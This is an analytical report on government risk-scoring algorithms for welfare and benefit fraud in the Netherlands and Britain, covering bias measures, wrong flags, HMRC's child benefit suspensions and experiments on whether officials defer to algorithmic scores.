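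The victim counts are the best evidence that the score does not explain most of the harm. By January 2024, the government had recognized 4,451 of the people selected for childcare checks as victims. About 35,000 parents were wrongly accused in all, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organizations that the Pulitzer Center republished. If the two counts are comparable, the model had selected only about one victim in eight. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the figures leave out 2013 and the government was still recognizing victims. Some of those 4,451 people may have been harmed for reasons unrelated to their selection.

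### Whether officials treated flagged parents more harshly

The benefits agency tested this directly in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Its staff reviewed 1,200 cases that the model had selected and 1,200 that the agency had picked in other ways. None of the reviewers had worked on the model's cases before, and two outside professors checked the design and results.

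The agency found no sign that officials had treated claimants more harshly when the model selected them. Officials had telephoned the claimant or a third party, such as a childcare provider, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Among childcare claimants who had not fully answered a letter, they sent reminders to 71 of 221 in the model group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group.

However, the agency considered the comparison cases high risk too. Finding that officials treated two groups of suspected claimants alike doesn't show that they treated either group well. The system automatically approved applicants with low scores, so they didn't face this kind of check. The reviewers also didn't assess whether the model's selections were justified or whether the officials' decisions were correct. The agency admitted that its comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable.

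The model could still harm people just by selecting them for a check, because the process was harsh for everyone in it. Selection delayed the first payment on a new application. For existing claims, the government says it kept paying the old amount during the check, but Amnesty writes that selection led to an immediate suspension.

### Findings, fines and compensation

In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a selection criterion and that it held no data on dual nationality. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that these statements were wrong or incomplete.

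A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A second inquiry found in 2024 that the tax authority had used statistically irrelevant indicators in its model and had not corrected for bias, which led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that officials had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. The authority had abandoned the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law. In February 2020, a Dutch court had halted SyRI, a separate system for linking data to find benefit fraud.

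The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The second fine was larger partly because the list went well beyond childcare benefit. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the tax authority had often recorded wrong details on the list and had told staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk.

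The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 about 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had been paid at least that much. Complicated procedures and changing political demands slowed the rest. In December 2024 the government had still not decided whether to offer compensation specifically for the use of the model. Compensation for some parents whom the model selected partly for their nationality, but who were never accused of fraud, could depend on that decision. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

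### Rotterdam's 315 variables

Dutch cities also score people on welfare. Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The model, which the consulting firm Accenture helped build, used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighborhood, marital status and language skills, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom.

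Some of the variables came from caseworkers' opinions of the people they met, which were still subjective after being turned into numbers. According to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker's note that someone's clothing, makeup or hair was unsuitable for a job application could affect the fraud score. A caseworker might write such a note to help the person find work, without knowing that it could also lead to an investigation.

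According to *Rotterdam risk scores*, the model passed the variables through 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next, and each tree ended in a number that contributed to the total score. The effect of one variable could therefore depend on many others, which makes it very hard to tell people why they scored highly. The city investigated people with the highest scores, although officials considered the scores when choosing cases and did not have to follow them.

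Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results. The city later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its code and its training data through freedom of information requests. They ran the model to see how its scores changed for different kinds of people, using test profiles based on interviews with people the city had investigated. The model gave high scores to both a mother struggling with money and a migrant man living in crowded housing in an ethnically mixed neighborhood. Ethnicity and place of birth were not among the variables, but the languages people spoke and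 how well they spoke Dutch could act as proxies for them.

This is strong evidence of how the model treated those characteristics, but it doesn't show how many real recipients the city wrongly investigated. That number also depends on how common such profiles were, what officials did with the scores and what the investigations found.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers already screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could replace the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more real errors.

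Smart Check used 15 variables, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each variable contributes to the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

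The city consulted outside experts and paid the accounting firm Deloitte €35,000 for advice. It also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project. In March 2022, it wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The objection is reasonable, although the model also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

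The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city also admitted that the label was partly subjective. These were serious weaknesses, because even a model whose scores can be fully explained will reproduce mistakes in its training labels.

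### Four ways to measure the same bias

The first version was biased against people without Dutch citizenship, but the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained the figures from the city:

| Measure for the first version | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong-flag share | 39.6% | 33.3% |
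| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was far more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so an official looking only at that share would think the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

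The measures give conflicting results because the data recorded errors at different rates in the two groups. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating. When these base rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't make all the measures equal for both groups at once.

Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

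That is a defensible aim, but it protects individuals less than it might seem to. To bring the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7%, the model would have to flag about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong (0.137 divided by 0.403, the share of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate), compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would still be about a third more likely to face an investigation, merely because the records showed more errors in their group.

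The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities whose cases were worth investigating, and more weight to those whose cases were not. It did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities, but afterward the gap nearly disappeared.

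Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction's new weights widened that gap. The city had not tested for this disparity. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that fixing the average for one group could leave problems in others, such as migrant women.

### The live pilot

Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to identify a real problem. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to get a wrong flag, and Dutch applicants were more likely to get one than non-Dutch applicants.

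The excess of flags is easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. More than half the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have raised the cut-off.

Chance may account for some of it, because 1,600 applications contain few wrong flags per group. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men. That 22% gap, or a larger one, would appear about one time in seven even if the model treated both sexes the same. The real number of wrong flags could make the evidence stronger or weaker than this. The pilot also lasted only a few months, so its applicants may not have been typical.

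It's unclear how direct the comparison with caseworkers was. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse, which helped report that article, says in its methodology that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The City of Amsterdam's public description of the pilot says an enforcement employee checked the model's label, which may be the review the article means. If so, the comparison was with how caseworkers had performed at other times, not with their judgments of the same people.

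In the pilot, this version of Smart Check, with this cut-off, therefore did not deliver what the city had promised. That doesn't establish that Smart Check was worse than caseworkers, or that no model could be fairer than they are. But the city also couldn't show that it was safe to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and he wanted about another year of testing.

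Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias. The city had spent about €500,000 on it, not including Deloitte's fee.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who had their own biases. In the city's tests, they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by dropping the model, the city was also choosing to keep this process. He was right that the city held the model to a stricter standard than its caseworkers. But the caseworkers' bias was also a reason to correct their work, and Amsterdam repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

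### How investigations shape the next model

All these models were trained on the results of earlier checks. An office can find errors only in cases it examines, so its records reflect which cases it chose to examine as well as who made mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 500 people with an error in their claim. The office distrusts group A and investigates twice as many of its members as group B's, choosing them at random.

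| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an error | 500 | 500 |
| People investigated | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 100 | 50 |
| Errors found per person in the group | 1% | 0.5% |
| Errors found per person investigated | 5% | 5% |

If a developer treats everyone without a recorded error as correct, group A looks twice as risky, and a model trained on these records would give group A's members higher scores. If the office then used all 3,000 of its investigations on group A the next year, it would find about 150 errors there and none in group B, and the new data would seem to prove the model right.

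A developer who used only the investigated cases would see the true rate of 5% in both groups, so investigating one group more often does not always bias a model. Amsterdam trained Smart Check only on past investigations, which avoids the first problem, but the people investigated were not a random sample because caseworkers had chosen whom to refer. Investigators had then decided what counted as a serious error. If they were stricter with some groups, the model could learn to flag those groups more often.

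Unanswered letters may also have distorted the childcare model's training data. Officials stopped many benefits after receiving no evidence from the parent. If the tax authority used those cases as examples of incorrect applications, the model would have given higher risk scores to people who resembled parents who hadn't replied. The regulator's description does not establish whether the authority did this, but anyone retraining such a model would need to separate proven errors from unanswered letters.

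Retraining does not always strengthen an earlier bias. The citizenship indicator lost its predictive value after several rounds, which the tax authority attributed to clearer public information and a better application form. The odds ratio for people of foreign descent also fell between 2014 and 2018, though it remained high. Neither result rules out feedback through other indicators, such as income.

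An office can measure the problem by investigating some applications at random, whatever their scores. In the invented example, this would show that both groups made errors equally often. But 95% of the people investigated would have made no error, and Amsterdam had built Smart Check to reduce needless investigations.

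## British checks on child benefit, housing benefit and Universal Credit

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), ran a successful pilot of a new check on child benefit, then changed the procedure before using it on a larger scale. Between August and October 2025, it suspended payments to 23,794 people who appeared from travel records to have left the country. About 61% of them were still eligible.

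HMRC pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families, and claimants normally have to live in the UK. After a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the parents until the child turns 16, so it relies on them to report a move abroad. Because some don't, HMRC began discussing travel data in 2021 with the Home Office, the department responsible for borders.

### How a missing return creates a wrong flag

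HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compared these with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and reported anyone who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It warned HMRC that the data could not conclusively show where a person lived, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

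The airlines' data showed who intended to travel, so if someone cancelled at the last minute, the outward journey could stay on record with no matching return. One family had turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

Other people did travel, but came home by a route the match didn't cover, because it used only flights. A parent who flew to France and took the ferry back appeared to have stayed in France. Someone in Northern Ireland might fly out of Belfast, return to Dublin and drive home across the land border.

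Some records were wrong or belonged to another traveler. Tina Pearson, a childminder in East Yorkshire, lost her payments although she said she had no passport and had not left the country in three years, according to GB News' *HMRC warning*.

### The payroll check

In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff used payroll records to look for these mistakes before contacting anyone. If a British employer was still paying someone after their supposed departure, that person had probably not emigrated, so HMRC did not contact them. This verification was independent but imperfect, because the records don't cover self-employed people and some employees work abroad.

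For the 2025 rollout, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after it had stopped payments. John-Paul Marks, its chief executive, told MPs that this was meant to "streamline the process", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC moved the check because experienced staff were not yet available and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers it used instead. Operations, analysis and policy staff made the change at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk to claimants.

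The travel search also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question parents about an absence that ended before their child was born.

HMRC's letters had also become harder to answer. People who had traveled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received a 14-page form with 73 questions, 27 of them about their partner. HMRC believes most of the suspended claimants got this version. In it, HMRC also asked for four pieces of evidence that the claimant lived in the UK: return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. Claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC ended the benefit if they didn't.

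In an internal report, HMRC defended suspending payments first, partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". It still expected about 64% of the cases to be ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not a computer, made each decision to suspend payments. Staff opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning October 20. Some may have trusted the travel data too much, but the people who designed the rollout made the more serious mistake by no longer requiring staff to check payroll records first, which left them little reason to doubt the data.

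### Counting the eligible claimants

The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the rollout, using the outcomes recorded by April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
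| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

HMRC made 5,327 of the rollout's 14,156 known wrong flags (38%) because it postponed the payroll check. If it had done the check first, it would still have suspended about 8,800 eligible people, nearly as many as the 9,000 it found ineligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* says that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning, a figure that appears to exclude everyone the payroll check later cleared.

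HMRC thinks the share of ineligible claimants fell because, once the problems emerged, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It also used a simpler payroll check that gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. Both changes could have cleared some people who had moved abroad. But HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, and the published totals don't separate them from people shown to be living abroad. The true number of ineligible claimants could be higher or lower than the figure in the table.

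HMRC's running totals were even harder to interpret. In November 2025 Marks told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that, by the end of October, HMRC had confirmed about 15% of the suspended claimants as eligible. This sounded like a small problem, but HMRC had not yet decided most of the cases. It later corrected its early figures after further quality checks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks (2026) gave the committee these revised totals in a letter that September:

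| Date | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

Among the cases closed by December, 92% of the flags were wrong. That was much too high an estimate for all the flags, because HMRC could clear eligible claimants as soon as it had some evidence but generally took longer to confirm that others were ineligible. A reliable estimate was available only once nearly all the cases had closed. Even then, HMRC reclassified about 300 people from ineligible to eligible between February and July, as claimants asked it to reconsider.

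The match was far less accurate in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 people HMRC investigated (90%) were eligible. Some of these errors were predictable from the routes people usually take home.

### The apology and the restart

Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called HMRC "cavalier with people's finances" and said dropping the checks had been a costly error. Marks apologized. HMRC had stopped opening cases at the end of October and begun checking payroll records for people whose benefit it had already suspended, which let it reinstate 5,327 payments by mid-November. It paid eligible families the money they had missed.

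Before the rollout, HMRC had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people affected. By February 2026 it had handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants. Some parents told reporters about the sudden loss of income and the stress of proving where they lived. By April, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It cited the low total as a sign that the effect on claimants had been limited, but the total is a poor measure of how many suffered financial loss or distress, because claimants had to show one or the other to be compensated.

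The scheme did find people who should not have been receiving child benefit. HMRC puts the savings from the rollout at £60 million, although it had expected £128 million in the first year. The National Audit Office said HMRC should not be deterred from trying new methods, but should manage the risks better. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing had not caught the problem, because its remit covered only the sharing and HMRC had not told it about the planned changes.

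A second parliamentary committee, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, opened an inquiry and invited written evidence until July 3, 2026. It planned to question officials about managing the risks of such trials (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026).

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. Staff now look at payroll records first, the travel data includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who traveled to Ireland. People have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and a second month before it ends the benefit. Eligible parents who reply to the first letter on time should not miss any money, but someone who misses both letters can still lose their payments.

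By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. That share is close to what HMRC would have found in 2025 if it had done the payroll check first, though it may change as HMRC closes the rest. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government had forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel history, this time with safeguards against questioning parents about absences from before their claim.

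### Housing benefit reviews

A housing benefit model had already performed much worse in use than in its pilot. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is responsible for most other British benefits, used an algorithm to flag housing benefit claims with a high risk of error. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, obtained the department's data. Its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that in the pilot, two of every three high-risk claims that officials reviewed were for the wrong amount.

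Over the next three years, only about one in three flagged claims was incorrect. More than 200,000 people had correct claims reviewed, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Those figures imply roughly 300,000 reviews in all. At the pilot's rate, about 100,000 would have been needless, so the department carried out about twice as many needless reviews as it should have expected.

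One hit in three may be much better than choosing claims at random, but the hit rate alone can't show whether it was. HMRC reported higher rates for its other checks, about 50% for child benefit and 40% for tax credits, but those benefits have different rules and kinds of error. A hit in the housing benefit reviews meant only that the amount was wrong, not necessarily that the claimant had been overpaid or had committed fraud.

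Big Brother Watch estimated that the needless reviews cost about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 each. At that price, an office can easily decide that a wrong flag hardly matters. The figure leaves out the burden on tenants, who may have to collect papers about their income and rent, perhaps with help from a relative or adviser, and then wait to learn whether they can still afford their home. If the review ends in their favor, their benefit stays the same.

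### Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, and those who can't wait may ask for an advance, which the DWP recovers from later payments. The department uses a machine-learning model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent, and officials then examine them.

In February 2024 the department analyzed whether the model treated different groups fairly. In December the Guardian reported that the analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model had wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. The department had not tested for disparities by race, sex or religion, and it withheld details of which groups fared worse, so outsiders couldn't tell how large or serious the differences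 were.

The department replied that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person always makes the final decision about a payment. Human review is a reasonable answer to the fear that a computer will refuse someone money, because an official who looks at the evidence can approve an honest request that the model flagged.

But the official sees the case only after the model has chosen it. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 10,000 honest applicants, if the model selects 5% of one group and 2% of the other, 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second have to go through an extra check. Even if the officials make no mistakes and approve all 700, the first group has had two and a half times as many needless checks. Any delay harms applicants, because people ask for an advance when they need the money urgently.

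Human review therefore limits one kind of harm but does not make the selection more equal. To support its reply, the department would need to publish how long honest applicants in each group waited and how often officials wrongly turned them down. HMRC's child benefit suspensions are another reason to ask for those figures, since a person decided each of them too.

### Bank-account checks

The DWP also promises to save money with its newest source of flags, checks by banks. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 allows it to require banks to look for signs that a benefit claimant has too much in savings or has stayed abroad too long. The department estimates that these two problems cost £1.5 billion in 2025–26 and expects the checks to save £1.2 billion by 2030–31, according to Eastern Eye's *New DWP bank checks aim to save £1.2bn by tackling benefit fraud*.

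Politicians have been pressing the department to recover more. In February 2026 the Public Accounts Committee called its target of reducing overpayments to 2.8% of benefit spending unambitious, according to Beyond the Vote's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026).

The checks cover accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance. The law excludes the State Pension. A bank compares each account with the department's criteria and may report the holders' names, balances, linked and joint accounts, and the dates of transactions abroad. It cannot send full statements or details of purchases, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026).

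A bank balance is better evidence of savings than an old flight booking is of emigration, but it can still mislead. Universal Credit generally has a savings limit of £16,000, but some money doesn't count toward it, and a claimant's joint account might hold a parent's savings. The dates of foreign transactions can also mislead if the other account holder was the one traveling. As with the payroll records, an official would need other information to tell these cases apart.

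The Department for Work and Pensions' stated safeguards are stronger than HMRC's were in 2025. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, the department says that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and that it cannot decide anyone's entitlement on the bank's information alone. Trained staff must make further enquiries before acting, and an independent reviewer will oversee the scheme, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Bank Account Checks Could Reach Pensioners' and Claimants' Linked Accounts*. British rules on automated decisions also make human involvement legally important.

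If payments do continue during those enquiries, a wrong flag should do much less damage than it did to the families whose payments HMRC suspended. But the assurances don't cover how much time staff will have for each case, or what happens to a claimant who never sees the department's message.

The department issued its first notice to a bank on October 26, 2026, and describes the current phase as "test and learn". A week later it declined to tell an opposition MP which bank had received it, saying that operational details could help fraudsters avoid the checks and might harm the commercial interests of the few institutions taking part. It also said it eventually expected "near full coverage" of people on the three benefits, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

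If banks checked five million accounts and wrongly flagged even only 1% of them, officials would have to clear 50,000 eligible people. The department can publish how many flags turn out to be wrong, and how many people lose payments because they didn't reply, without revealing its criteria. HMRC's changing totals are a reason to wait until nearly all the test cases have closed before using those figures to justify an expansion.

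## Experiments and field studies on whether officials over-rely on algorithms

HMRC's child benefit suspensions are weak evidence of how far its staff trusted the travel data, because the staff were following a set procedure. A researcher measuring deference to an algorithm needs to know what the same officials would have done without it, with advice from a person, or with a different score.

### Which teacher to dismiss

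In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for over-reliance on algorithms in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told about half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. They told everyone the scores were 95% accurate.

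The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. The teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, but the one with a 4 never had the worst written evaluation, and in some versions she had the best. A participant who dismissed her was following the score over the written evaluations.

Participants in the first two experiments were members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards without a professional qualification. Participants in the last experiment were civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

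| Experiment | Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer, algorithm's score | Dismissed the lowest scorer, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every group, at least 77% dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. The small differences among members of the public could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when they thought it came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias.

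Even the 11% may overstate how many people deferred to the score. Across the two experiments with members of the public, 9% of those given the algorithm's scores dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of those who dismissed the lowest scorer may likewise have been guessing or weighing the evidence in their own way.

Pooling the two experiments with the public gives 11.1% for the algorithm and 10.5% for the consultants, but given the margin of error, the true figure for the algorithm could be anywhere from about 8% to 15%. Because the test compared the algorithm with human advice, it would have found no difference even if participants had deferred completely to both sources and ignored the written evidence in every decision.

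The experiment also had no correct answer about which teacher was weakest, so participants' willingness to reject the score doesn't show that they judged well. A board that believed the 95% figure might reasonably have given the score more weight than most participants did.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People may also accept an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group of the person being judged. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In March 2020, they tested for it by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the name El Amrani, common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. They included only the 792 participants of Dutch descent in the analysis.

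| Source of the score | Dismissed her when she had a Dutch name | Dismissed her when she had a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Both together | 8.6% | 12.3% |

The combined difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

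Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. The researchers point out that the contrast between the two sources could be due to chance, so they treat the bias as applying to both. That is a fair reading of the statistics, but the difference was only one point among participants judging an algorithm's advice.

The civil servants, by contrast, dismissed the lowest scorer less often when she had a Moroccan name (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%). They took part in February 2021, a month after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of them mentioned the scandal.

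Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. There is some support for the claim about wariness. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants', a difference that could be due to chance. But the civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The last experiment changed both the kind of participant and the timing, so it can't establish which mattered. The panel was also older than the Dutch civil service, with an average age of 55, and had a smaller share of women.

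Research on American criminal courts more strongly suggests selective adherence. In two 2019 papers by Green and Chen, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarize, members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with or without a risk score. They followed the score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Kentucky court records had a similar pattern. After a 2011 reform made risk scores mandatory in pretrial release decisions, judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

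These studies show that having a person make the final decision can add a bias that the algorithm didn't have. They don't test automation bias well, because they didn't present the score alongside evidence that contradicted it.

### Hotline workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study officials' decisions in real cases. In August 2016 the county began giving its child-abuse hotline workers, who decide whether to send an investigator, a risk score from 1 to 20 for most of the families reported to them. If the score for a child's likelihood of being removed from home was 18 or more, the system labeled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

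For a time, the system misread some entries in families' records as zero, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

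The tool changed which families workers chose to investigate. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterward, they investigated 71% of such cases. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The officials sometimes overrode the system. They investigated only 66% of the cases it labeled mandatory, and 57% of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. Their decisions matched the corrected scores better than the scores shown on screen.

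The officials did best when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When the displayed score was too high, there was a clear drop in investigations only in the top range. A wrong flag in voter-roll or benefits administration is this second kind of error, since it makes an innocent person look suspicious, whereas the study's most encouraging finding concerns people whose scores were too low.

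De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could still hear the allegation and look up the family's records, including entries the system had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so workers hired later might not do as well. Social-service practitioners interviewed for *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) had the same worry about junior colleagues, though they were giving opinions rather than measurements.

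The county didn't assign the faulty scores at random, and a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have displayed, whether or not it was wrong about the child. The workers may not have noticed any errors. Workers who decided from the call and the records, without giving the score much thought, would have produced much the same pattern.

### A randomized trial in child protection

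Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized experiment with a similar score in a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The model used child-welfare records that the workers could already see. Teams could choose whether to consult the score, and did so in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access.

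The trial included a sample of 4,681 and about 170 workers. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. Teams with the score investigated the same share of families overall as teams without it, and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. The children therefore seem to have benefited from something other than teams following the scores.

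Grimon and Mills found from notes of the teams' discussions that teams with access to the score talked more about matters it left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The score may have saved them from having to piece together the family's history, leaving more time to discuss the new allegation. The gains were greatest in complicated cases.

Access to the score also led teams to investigate fewer low-scoring Black children, whom they investigated at unusually high rates without it. This result is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The broader reductions in disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and income were not statistically significant.

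This trial is the strongest evidence here that a score can help officials, because it was randomized and used hospital records to measure harm. It doesn't establish how often the teams followed a bad score, since nobody deliberately gave them wrong ones. The trial also had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers relied on statistical estimates to conclude that people with the score would outperform the score alone.

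The setting was also unusually favorable because the workers knew what went into the score, had information it did not include and had to discuss each case with colleagues.

### Why Polish job counselors rarely changed a profile

Poland's public employment service gave its counselors much less discretion. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 questions about their "distance from labour market" and "job readiness". Eight answers came from existing records, and a counselor filled in the rest during an interview. About a third were placed in the lowest profile, which in practice left most of them with no support.

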